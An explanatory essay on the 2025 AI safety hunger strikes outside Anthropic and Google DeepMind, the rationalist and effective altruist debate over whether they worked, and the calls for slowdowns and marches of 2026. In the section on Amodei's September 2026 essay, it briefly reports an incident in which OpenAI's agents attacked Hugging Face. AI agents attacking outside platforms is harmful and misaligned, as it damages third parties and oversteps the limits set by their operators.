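# The debate among effective altruists and rationalists over the 2025 AI safety hunger strikes

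## What the strikers did and what they asked for

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two AI companies to protest the race to build ever more powerful AI. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in London. They took water, electrolytes and vitamins, but no calories.

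The strikers wanted to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The leading companies hope these models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and perhaps to superintelligence, which would surpass them. The strikers thought nobody knew how to control such a system and that building one could lead to human extinction.

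Many people who heard about the fasts shared that fear but still thought the fasts were a mistake. They argued with the strikers' defenders mainly on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and AI risk, and the members of the community around it are called rationalists. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most.

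### The three fasts

Reichstadter was 45, a father of two and an experienced protester. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes him as a former jeweller from Florida who put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, demanding that the mayor declare a climate emergency. That June, after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington.

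Reichstadter came to AI protest through two groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI holds that nobody should build superintelligence until they can do it safely, while Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on building it. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. The two wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI's code of conduct requires members to obey the law, so they helped to found Stop AI, whose members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. The hunger strike was milder than Reichstadter's earlier protest at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where police arrested him for chaining the doors.

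Newspapers in September 2025 described Reichstadter as Stop AI's founder, but according to Morgan, Reichstadter had left the group in August amid internal disputes and has acted independently since. The fast therefore looks more like one person's decision than a group campaign, though Reichstadter continued to explain Stop AI's principles to interviewers during it.

Reports disagree by a day about when Reichstadter's hunger strike began. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* says that Reichstadter ate a last dinner on 31 August and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic on 1 September. Morgan also gives 1 September as the first day. But SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counts Tuesday 9 September as the eighth day, and Zhou's report, with a photograph from 10 September, describes the ninth,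 so both counts start on 2 September. Most likely, some people counted the day in progress and others only completed days, in which case the strike began on 1 September. The date of Reichstadter's letter to Anthropic's chief executive is harder to settle. Reichstadter told other reporters that it was delivered on the first day of the protest, while Zhou gives 2 September.

Morgan and Futurism agree that Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, which puts its end at about 30 September. Nobody at Anthropic had given in by then, and Morgan mentions no medical emergency. Reichstadter's closing statement condemned the companies and the "corrupt and inept governments" that, in Reichstadter's view, protected them.

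In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), Trazzi, a 29-year-old from France, described studying computer science and AI in Paris, then AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Trazzi later worked as an engineer before making videos about AI policy. The London fast began on 5 September, according to ThePrint, which matches Business Insider's count of days. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that the strikers had not coordinated beforehand, but Trazzi's opening statement said the London strike was in support of the one in San Francisco.

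Trazzi's strike was the shortest. On Thursday 11 September, the seventh day, Trazzi announced that it was over. The San Francisco Standard reported that it ended because Trazzi had fainted and two doctors had advised eating again.

Sheremet, who had flown in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi, carried on alone. ThePrint reported that his fast ended on 23 September after 16 days. The San Francisco Standard, reporting on the weekend of 13 September, wrote that he had started six days before. Both reports fit a start on 7 September. Sheremet had said at the outset that he would fast for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Google did nothing, and he stopped within that period. The London strike therefore has two end dates, twelve days apart, one for each man.

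### Two different demands

Reichstadter asked Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop immediately, without waiting for other companies, and to repair the harm they had already done. He also asked them to do all they could to stop the wider AI race and to make sure the public understood how much danger it was in.

The letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Reichstadter left with the security guard in the lobby, repeated the call to stop and added a fallback. If Amodei refused, he should meet Reichstadter and explain in person what right the company had to endanger other people's lives. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," Reichstadter told Wilkins. At various times Reichstadter told reporters that the strike would go on until the company responded, until Amodei acknowledged it, or until Amodei agreed to meet. Ending the fast therefore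 required much less of Amodei than the headline demand. A meeting would have taken an hour or so, whereas halting frontier development would have meant giving up the work for which investors had just given Anthropic some $13 billion.

Reichstadter also did not think that Anthropic could end the danger by itself. Zhou reports a call for the world's major powers to agree to prohibit advanced AI, and one of the demands Reichstadter listed for The San Francisco Standard was that Anthropic use its resources to help bring about international negotiations. He was not protesting narrow AI, and told Business Insider that "very limited systems" could do great things without the same risks.

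*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) relayed Trazzi's statement to LessWrong on 6 September. The statement starts in much the same terms, with a call on DeepMind's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race. Trazzi then asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, to state publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier AI models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Sheremet made the same request in the same words. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

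A company that makes this kind of conditional promise gives up nothing until its rivals make it too. Trazzi told Business Insider that once enough company heads had made the promise in public, the result would be "global coordination around a pause". One of the main disputes on the forums was whether company heads were the right people to ask.

The wording of the demand varied. In the statement, Hassabis was to promise a halt to *development*. In Trazzi (2025), *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay from the fourth day of the fast, the promise was not to *release* another frontier model. A company could keep the second promise while training ever stronger models and using them internally. The danger that most worried Trazzi in that essay was AI that automates its own research and builds its own successors, which could happen without any release. The promise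 to halt development addresses this danger, and most people on the forums discussed that version.

The San Francisco Standard treated the two demands as the same, writing that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused as well. But in his statement, Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did, which fits Stop AI's view that the technology is too dangerous for anyone to build. Trazzi's request would let DeepMind continue as long as one major rival did.

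Both men chose companies whose leaders, Amodei and Hassabis, had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some LessWrong readers thought Anthropic was an odd target because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors. A few hours before starting the London fast, Trazzi replied that OpenAI would probably have removed a protester sooner, given its history with Stop AI, whereas many Anthropic employees cared about safety and would argue among themselves about a man starving at their door. He also thought a meeting with the leadership was more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

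The strikers did not get a meeting. Neither company answered Business Insider's request for comment in the first week, and Anthropic had still made no public statement by mid-September. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither company ever responded to the protest. But one LessWrong commenter relayed Trazzi's report of private conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a prominent researcher there, who was "vaguely sympathetic". None of these conversations committed DeepMind to anything.

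### Reichstadter's own reasons

On day 16 Reichstadter gave a long video interview, and the interviewer posted extracts on LessWrong. Reichstadter's reasons were mainly personal. "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster," Reichstadter said, and spoke of a duty to do everything possible to leave a world for the children. Someone who reasons like this may keep fasting even if the odds of success are poor, which partly explains why critics who asked for a plan were dissatisfied.

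In the interview, Reichstadter also argued for the strike's effectiveness by citing the American civil rights movement. He pointed to the children's march in the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which, by his figures, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He said the arrests changed how the country saw segregation, got the national government's attention and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. "Directly" is a strong word, since the law took another year to pass and depended on much else. The larger difficulty is that Birmingham was a mass action by a well-organised movement, while Reichstadter was alone outside Anthropic with a chair and a chalkboard. The precedent supports the movement he hoped to start better than it supports the fast.

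Reichstadter believed that the public was ready for such a movement, and reported talking to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, many of whom agreed at once that AI was going to kill everyone. This is weak evidence about the public at large, because people who stop to talk to a protester are not a fair sample. Reichstadter was also asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, was not on hunger strike too, and replied, "People can find many different reasons not to do things."

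### Who argued, and where

The strikers published their statements on X, and supporters copied them to the forums, where some drew little discussion. Remmelt's post of Trazzi's statement received no comments on LessWrong, and on the EA Forum *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* received one, from a reader who called the strike a memorable example of one hunger strike inspiring another.

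In the EA Forum thread about Reichstadter, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter wrote that the fast looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post to the moderators so that others would not copy it. Another commenter had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and put the chance that they work at about 90 per cent. They were very unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes, but thought that many effective altruists dismissed protest too quickly.

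Mikhail Samin began the fullest exchange, which took place on LessWrong. Samin runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 70 to 85 per cent, and wants governments to be able to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI before people know how to do it safely. In a long comment that began by praising the strikers' courage, Samin concluded that the hunger strikes would not work and that nobody should risk their life on them. Samin had talked to Reichstadter before the fast began and had not heard a credible theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action is supposed to achieve its goal.

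Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to the London strike. Samin agreed on that point but on little else. Other commenters discussed whether it is moral to portray company heads as villains, how much publicity is worth, and whether a striker who is not prepared to die has any leverage. Trazzi proposed revisiting the question at the end of the year, and one participant scheduled an email to remind them both on 20 December. Trazzi (2026) followed up on 8 January 2026 in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, offering Samin a 22-minute documentary as the best explanation of why the strike had been worth doing.

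## Whether company heads could grant the demands, or governments should have been asked

Samin did not object to hunger strikes in general, and wrote that they can be very powerful when the striker has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. The striker harms only himself, so the pressure has to come from onlookers, who see someone suffering, learn that one person could end it by doing something reasonable, and blame that person for holding out. The target gives in once being blamed is worse than conceding.

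Samin added two requirements. The public must already see the protest as legitimate, since otherwise the striker has little sympathy to draw on. The target must also be able to advance the cause by giving in.

Samin shared the strikers' wish to end the race but thought their protests failed most of these tests. Samin thought AI companies would not stop their main work because a few outsiders were fasting, and that most people did not yet believe halting AI called for a hunger strike. On strategy, it seemed to Samin that Reichstadter was fasting because it felt like the proper thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting".

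Trazzi replied that DeepMind could accept his own demand. Given Hassabis's public statements about AI safety, a promise to halt if everyone else halted was "a reasonable thing to state". This is a fair defence of the London strike, since Trazzi, unlike Reichstadter, was not asking for any immediate sacrifice. But Samin doubted that such an easy promise would change anything.

### The empty-threat argument

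One commenter had put another objection to Trazzi in person before the London fast began. If Trazzi was not willing to die, DeepMind should ignore him. If he did die, he would make the world worse, because he could do more for the cause alive, and DeepMind should still ignore him. The argument covers four cases:

| | DeepMind ignores the strike | DeepMind gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Striker stops before serious harm** | The strike ends and DeepMind has lost little | The striker wins, but DeepMind had no threat to escape |
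| **Striker is ready to die** | The cause loses a worker and DeepMind carries on | The striker lives, but DeepMind can expect more strikers |

The commenter did not explain why a company should refuse to give in to someone who is ready to die. A likely reason is the risk of encouraging more strikers, shown in the bottom right cell.

The argument is weakest in the bottom left cell, which assumes that a hunger striker's death at DeepMind's door would do the company little harm. The mechanism Samin described depends on such a death harming the target a great deal. Nobody on the forum had evidence about how much harm it would do.

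A threat also only has to be worse for its target than the concession. Trazzi wanted a sentence from Hassabis, and Reichstadter would have settled for a meeting with Amodei. A week or two of bad press might have won either, without anyone being ready to die. Neither company made even these small concessions, so they probably felt very little pressure.

The same commenter pointed out that Sheremet, who planned to fast for one to three weeks, was plainly not threatening to starve to death. The commenter described Trazzi's theory of change as "If I do this, other people might", and thought Sheremet's arrival had partly confirmed it. Someone else found this a weak answer, arguing that if the new strikers were also unwilling to die, the threat would still be empty, and if they were willing, Trazzi would have drawn them into more danger than he accepted for himself.

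Other defenders said the strikes were meant to gain publicity, not to coerce. This fits Trazzi and Sheremet better than Reichstadter, who was holding out for a response.

### Pressure from staff and from rival companies

Trazzi hoped to reach people inside the companies. He favored protesting at Anthropic partly because he believed its safety-minded staff had real influence there. His example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He believed the main pressure on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, one of its investors, and from these employees.

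Trazzi also expected Amodei to be easier to embarrass than other company heads. Amodei had said he had done more than any of them to warn the public about AI, so he would look inconsistent if he acted against someone giving a similar warning. Trazzi thought strikes outside other companies would probably follow, and hours later he started one himself.

Samin called these reasons obvious and superficial, and was also unimpressed by Trazzi's talks with two DeepMind employees and David Silver. The commenter who reported the talks had not expected even these, and moved towards Trazzi's side. Samin replied that some people at DeepMind already thought catastrophe more likely than Yudkowsky did. Samin expected them to sympathise with a hunger striker but questioned whether they would do anything differently, though the strike might give them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues.

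The commenter also suggested that the strikers needed only one company head to give in, because if Hassabis responded in public, the heads who stayed silent would look worse. Samin doubted that an answer from Hassabis would make Amodei look like a villain, and offered to bet on it. Samin could imagine an exception if a journalist then put the question to Amodei and he could no longer avoid it.

### Whether to cast company heads as villains

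Trazzi denied that he was portraying Hassabis as a villain and asked Samin for a source. Samin answered that a hunger strike had that effect whatever Trazzi intended, so anyone who did not want it should choose another kind of protest.

One reader asked whether any protest avoids the problem, since protesters always imply that the target is doing something wrong. The reader added that if the wrong is "causing human extinction", the audience will see the target as a villain without being told to. Samin replied that most protests condemn a decision and ask someone to reverse it, whereas a hunger strike condemns the target's character by making the target responsible for a person's suffering.

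Another participant defended that view, arguing that company heads may be pursuing status and profit and believing whatever is most comfortable, when people in their position ought to check seriously whether they are building something that will kill everyone. The participant thought this was less likely of Hassabis and Amodei than of other heads, but did not rule it out for them.

Samin had no objection to calling people evil, but did not see how a hunger strike supported this charge. A man's refusal to eat gives the public almost no information about how carefully Amodei has studied the risks. The other participant answered that the company heads' silence was at least some evidence that they lacked empathy. Perhaps it was, but a chief executive can take the danger seriously without responding to a protester, and meeting one would not necessarily stop him from taking reckless risks. Samin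 seems right that the strikes could make company heads look cold without showing whether they were negligent.

### What a conditional promise is worth

Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. The condition in Trazzi's demand would therefore almost certainly never be met, and a promise from Hassabis would matter only as a statement of his position. Samin asked why Trazzi had not told Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same with its own companies.

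A commenter who was otherwise sceptical of the strikes called Trazzi's demand "a very smart move" for the same reason that Samin disliked it. The other companies would refuse, the commenter argued, so DeepMind could make the promise without giving anything up, and campaigners for a pause would still get a lot of publicity.

Both could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a halt by every company is worth 1,000 points and cannot happen without DeepMind. The direct value of DeepMind's promise is then 1,000 times the chance that all the others agree. Suppose also that a public statement from Hassabis supporting a halt is worth 5 points as a signal, whatever the other companies do.

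| Chance that all the others agree | Direct value | Value as a signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With these numbers, the signal is worth more than the commitment when the chance of agreement is below 0.5 per cent. Samin was looking at the direct value in the bottom rows, while the defender was looking at the signal.

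The chance of agreement may not be fixed, however. Trazzi hoped that each promise would make the next one easier to get. If Hassabis's statement raised the chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it would be worth far more than the table's third row suggests. But 5 points may be too many for the signal. When everyone expects the other companies to refuse, a promise to follow them is weak evidence of what DeepMind would do if they agreed.

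Samin's alternative would have asked more of Hassabis, because a government might do what he requested. Hassabis would have been less likely to agree to it, but his agreement would have been more useful.

In another LessWrong thread, one writer asked why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Hassabis and Amodei couldn't agree among themselves to pause without government involvement, since all four said that AI posed a huge risk. One answer was that chief executives control their companies less than they like people to think.

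### Hassabis's answer and the marches of 2026

Hassabis came close to making the statement about four months after the London strike. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. His reply, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), began "I think so."

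But Hassabis did not make the promise Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for, that DeepMind would halt. Advocating a pause in answer to a hypothetical question commits a company to much less than that promise would. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that he and Amodei also insisted they could not slow down alone. Hassabis said that a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The article described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to go first.

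Hassabis had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later explained that a pause would need the whole world, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a long pause could backfire, because chips would keep improving and after ten years a lone programmer might have the power of a data centre at home. This second objection applies even to a pause that every company joins, unless it also covers hardware.

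Campaigners took the Davos answer as a success. Stop The AI Race (2026), the campaign behind the marches that Trazzi later organised, recalled the September 2025 request, reported that Hassabis was now open to the idea, and concluded, "Public pressure works." Its only evidence was that his answer came after the request. Hassabis told Chang that he was already on record about what he wanted, and that scientific collaboration near the arrival of AGI had always been his dream. Chang may have known about the hunger strikes, but there is no evidence that they prompted the question.

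The campaign then tried to use one company head's answer to pressure the others, much as the LessWrong commenter had suggested. It declared that Hassabis had taken the first step and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn. The new demand also filled a gap in the 2025 version by requiring that the other companies halt "credibly" and that independent auditors check them.

Protesters took similar demands to the companies three times in the first seven months of 2026:

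- On 28 February, more than 300 people marched in London to ask company heads to support a pause in public. PauseAI (2026) described this as a first step towards binding international regulation.
- On 21 March, protesters went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted dozens of them. Trazzi told her that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this".
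- On 11 July, another march went through San Francisco with the same demand. Trazzi had expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and explained beforehand that it was not enough for company heads to say what they expected to do, because that is not a commitment.

The writer Robin Sloan said in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined the July march because of the demand's "elegance" and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such hedged demands "can only rally so many people".

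Anthropic, meanwhile, moved further from what Reichstadter had wanted. In February 2026 it revised its responsible scaling policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, presented the March protest as following that decision. The decision is also a reason not to rely on Trazzi's own demand, since a company could later withdraw any voluntary promise to pause.

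By June, Anthropic was saying that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never agree to one ("Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced").

### Company heads ask governments to act

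In July 2026, company heads began to do roughly what Samin had wanted Trazzi to request. Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body and that companies submit new models to it 30 days before launch. Semafor reported that, under the proposal, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if serious risks emerged. The rules would cover frontier models from all countries. Hassabis called the US government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's best models that June "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

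Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Trazzi had been right that many employees cared about safety and would act on it, though nothing connects their statement to the hunger strikers.

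The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky was unimpressed by company heads who asked for help slowing down. "They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Reichstadter took the same position. The companies gave the same answer as at Davos, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up as the claim that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

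Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September 2026, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, publicly agreed. Giansiracusa had wrongly predicted what Musk would say, though his prediction about Musk's actions had not yet been disproved.

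Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees without waiting for its rivals, but looked to the government for other measures. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with power to block unsafe ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic.

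The essay had more immediate causes than a hunger strike a year earlier. An Anthropic employee had resigned days before the essay with a public warning about safety, and Amodei cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the essay also revealed a training delay at Anthropic. But Amodei still opposed a general pause. He asked for slower development under government supervision, well short of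 what any of the three strikers had demanded.

These events support Samin's choice of request. Company heads proved willing to ask for government action, so Trazzi could realistically have demanded that they do so. But such a request may achieve little by itself. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

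Protesters had already begun to look for a more responsive government. Days after Amodei's September essay, Trazzi wrote that Washington had yet to answer the company heads, and he called a march to San Francisco City Hall. This time the protesters demanded that the mayor and the board of supervisors declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on the morning of 17 September, probably at the same event.

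Reichstadter also changed his target, fasting at San Francisco City Hall that September for an emergency order. He had made a similar demand of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over the climate in 2022. Unlike a rival chief executive, a city can issue orders that a company must obey. But an order from San Francisco would not bind DeepMind in London or any company in China, and Anthropic and OpenAI could try to move the work elsewhere.

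## Whether the strikes drew useful attention or harmed the movement's image

Many of the strikers' defenders thought a hunger strike could work by making the public notice the danger, though they did not expect a company to give in.

Supporters of the strikes argue that few people would go without food, which is unpleasant and somewhat dangerous, for a cause they did not believe in. Onlookers can therefore see that the striker is sincere, and they wonder what could frighten someone so much. Reporters write about the strike, and more people hear that AI might kill everyone. With enough repetition, supporters argue, the idea enters the Overton window, the range of views that the public treats as acceptable to discuss, and politicians can act on it without looking foolish.

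People on the forums usually made only part of this argument. One LessWrong commenter wrote that extinction risk from AI needed to enter the Overton window and called this "a very reasonable theory of change". The commenter added that fasting might suit some worried people better than research, and could have an unusually large effect while hardly anyone else was doing it. Another thread discussed a man who livestreamed a fast of at least 18 days to call for a US-China treaty. A defender there conceded that the fast alone would not change company policy, but argued that people would wonder why he was suffering on purpose, which would draw attention to his arguments.

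Reichstadter's opening statement had appealed to consistency: "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." People who warn that everyone may soon die but carry on as normal can seem insincere. More than a year later, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, noticed the same gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

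### What onlookers learn from a fast

Samin accepted that a hunger strike can show how seriously someone takes an issue, but thought this was the wrong message because it only shows that somebody is very scared. In Samin's view, the public needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so.

An example with invented numbers shows how little an onlooker might learn about AI from a hunger strike. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as the strikers believe. She thinks somebody would be 90 per cent likely to go on hunger strike if it is, and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, because people also fast over mistaken fears. By Bayes' rule, hearing about the strike should raise her estimate of the danger only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11 per cent, even if she is certain that the striker is sincere.

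The defenders could accept this calculation because they wanted the fast to lead people to the arguments rather than replace them. Whether the fast did this depended heavily on what reporters wrote.

### What the press reported

Within days of the London strike's start, Business Insider had published two articles about it and Trazzi had given three more interviews in 24 hours. He later listed The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde among the outlets that covered the strike.

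Some of this coverage explained the strikers' reasons. Business Insider published a first-person essay by Trazzi, who described how AI had changed since 2019, when he thought it was not particularly dangerous. Futurism reported that Reichstadter had reached the "ketosis phase", in which the body burns fat for energy. That detail is natural in a story about a hunger strike, but it doesn't help readers understand the risk from AI.

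The coverage was not hostile, however. Futurism wrote that Reichstadter's efforts to mobilise others were "already bearing fruit". The San Francisco Standard introduced the strikers roughly as they would have described themselves, as three men with deep concerns about a threat to human existence.

The EA Forum commenter who had called Reichstadter's fast close to self-harm expected it to draw attention almost entirely from effective altruists and rationalists who were already open to its message. The commenter argued that AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and that Anthropic was not even the best-known company neglecting it. The commenter also suspected that the fast's hidden purpose was to show loyalty to other AI safety radicals.

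Most people who watch Sky News or read The Telegraph are not effective altruists, so the commenter was wrong about the audience. But there is no evidence that the coverage persuaded these viewers and readers, since nobody seems to have polled them.

Samin told Trazzi that American media rarely give hunger strikes wide coverage, and promised to "(somewhat) change my mind" if any of the interviews went viral in the US with a good message. The strikes probably failed this harder test, since three of the four outlets Trazzi listed are European and there is no sign that any American story spread far beyond its outlet's usual readers. But Samin did not say how many readers would count as viral, so the two could still disagree about the result.

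A more recent hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was still fasting on 2 December. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. The headline mentioned Callender's demand for an "AI might kill everyone" warning, so even people who read no further saw the claim.

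This answers half of Samin's objection, because readers learn what the striker fears, but not which experts share the fear or why. Other demands may have been less helpful. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reported that Callender wanted Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", and had to explain that RSI meant recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself. Callender also wanted the company to put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, which a reader who has never worried about AI could easily find absurd.

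### Attention of the wrong kind

One LessWrong commenter thought the strikes had positive expected value, meaning that, on average, they could be expected to do more good than harm. The commenter thought attention mattered most, so long as it was not totally hostile, and suggested that campaigners ask whether they were getting attention, whether it was generally positive, and whether they were lying or breaking the law.

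Samin replied that attention was a very bad thing to optimise for, because "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots" get it too. Campaigners should instead, Samin argued, mobilise existing support and emphasise that, unlike cranks, they have sound arguments and make predictions that come true. Samin thought a hunger strike was more likely to make their views marginal than mainstream.

The critic and the defender disagreed less than it seemed, since both wanted the attention to be positive. They mainly disagreed about how the public would react to this protest.

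The commenter who had argued with Trazzi in person before the London fast agreed that the strikes had "kinda worked" as a publicity stunt, but worried that they moved the "salience-weighted average of public AI advocacy" towards Stop AI. On this view, people form their picture of a movement from the members they see most. If hunger strikers are 1 per cent of the people working on AI risk but appear in half the news stories about it, the public will think of the movement as half hunger strikers.

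The press coverage partly supports this worry. Reporters linked Stop AI to Reichstadter's fast even though he had already left the group. But The San Francisco Standard mixed up the two demands, which made Reichstadter sound more moderate than he was.

A shift towards Stop AI might not be harmful. Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics its radical flank. A radical flank can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the public distrust the whole movement. Ozden and Glover reviewed the research in *What makes a protest movement successful*, written for Social Change Lab, a research group aligned with effective altruism. They found some evidence that a nonviolent radical flank helps a movement succeed. This slightly favours the strikers' defenders, but the review found stronger evidence that large numbers of participants help, and the strikes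 had few.

Concern about the movement's image grew in 2026. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's best assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. The same article described the March protest in San Francisco as mostly male and nearly all white, with signs that few outsiders would understand, such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

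In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its name still appeared in the story. So it is realistic to worry that one person's actions will affect how people see the rest of the movement. But a hunger striker harms nobody else, and Transformer argued that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. If so, discouraging every dramatic protest could also damage the movement's image.

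### What research on protest can tell us

Samin offered to bet that people who understand how movements achieve their goals would judge these hunger strikes unfavourably. Nobody took the bet, but Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) had already asked 120 academics related questions. The academics ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, above media coverage. 69 per cent thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes that already had high public awareness and support, such as climate change.

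This doesn't help the strikers much, because one man sitting in a folding chair disrupts very little and extinction risk was not a popular cause in 2025. Transformer cites a poll from that year in which it ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

The most careful evidence in the dispute came from the commenter who put the chance that large nonviolent protests work at about 90 per cent. The figure matches the one in *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025), a review of five studies that mostly used rain as a natural experiment. Rain keeps some protesters at home, and where it falls on a given day is close to random. Researchers can therefore compare counties that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with those that stayed dry, and attribute later differences in voting to the protest.

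One of these studies, by Madestam and colleagues, found that rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies in 2009 reduced the later Republican vote by about 1 per cent of the population. To check that this was not a coincidence, they tested rain on 627 other dates and found that almost none predicted the vote as well as rain on the day of the rallies. Dickens left a study of Black Lives Matter protests out of the combined estimate because it failed a similar check, in which rain a month before the protests began seemed to matter nearly as much as rain during them.

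Dickens combined the Tea Party study with one on the Women's March of 2017. The combined results suggest that the favoured side's vote share rises by about 12 percentage points when an extra 1 per cent of the population protests. The Women's March study found that the march won votes for women candidates, although one participant in the LessWrong thread had named it as a recent protest that achieved nothing.

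The estimate is fragile. To account for unpublished research, Dickens added two hypothetical studies that found no effect, and the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Dickens disclosed having donated to PauseAI US and wanting to find that protests work.

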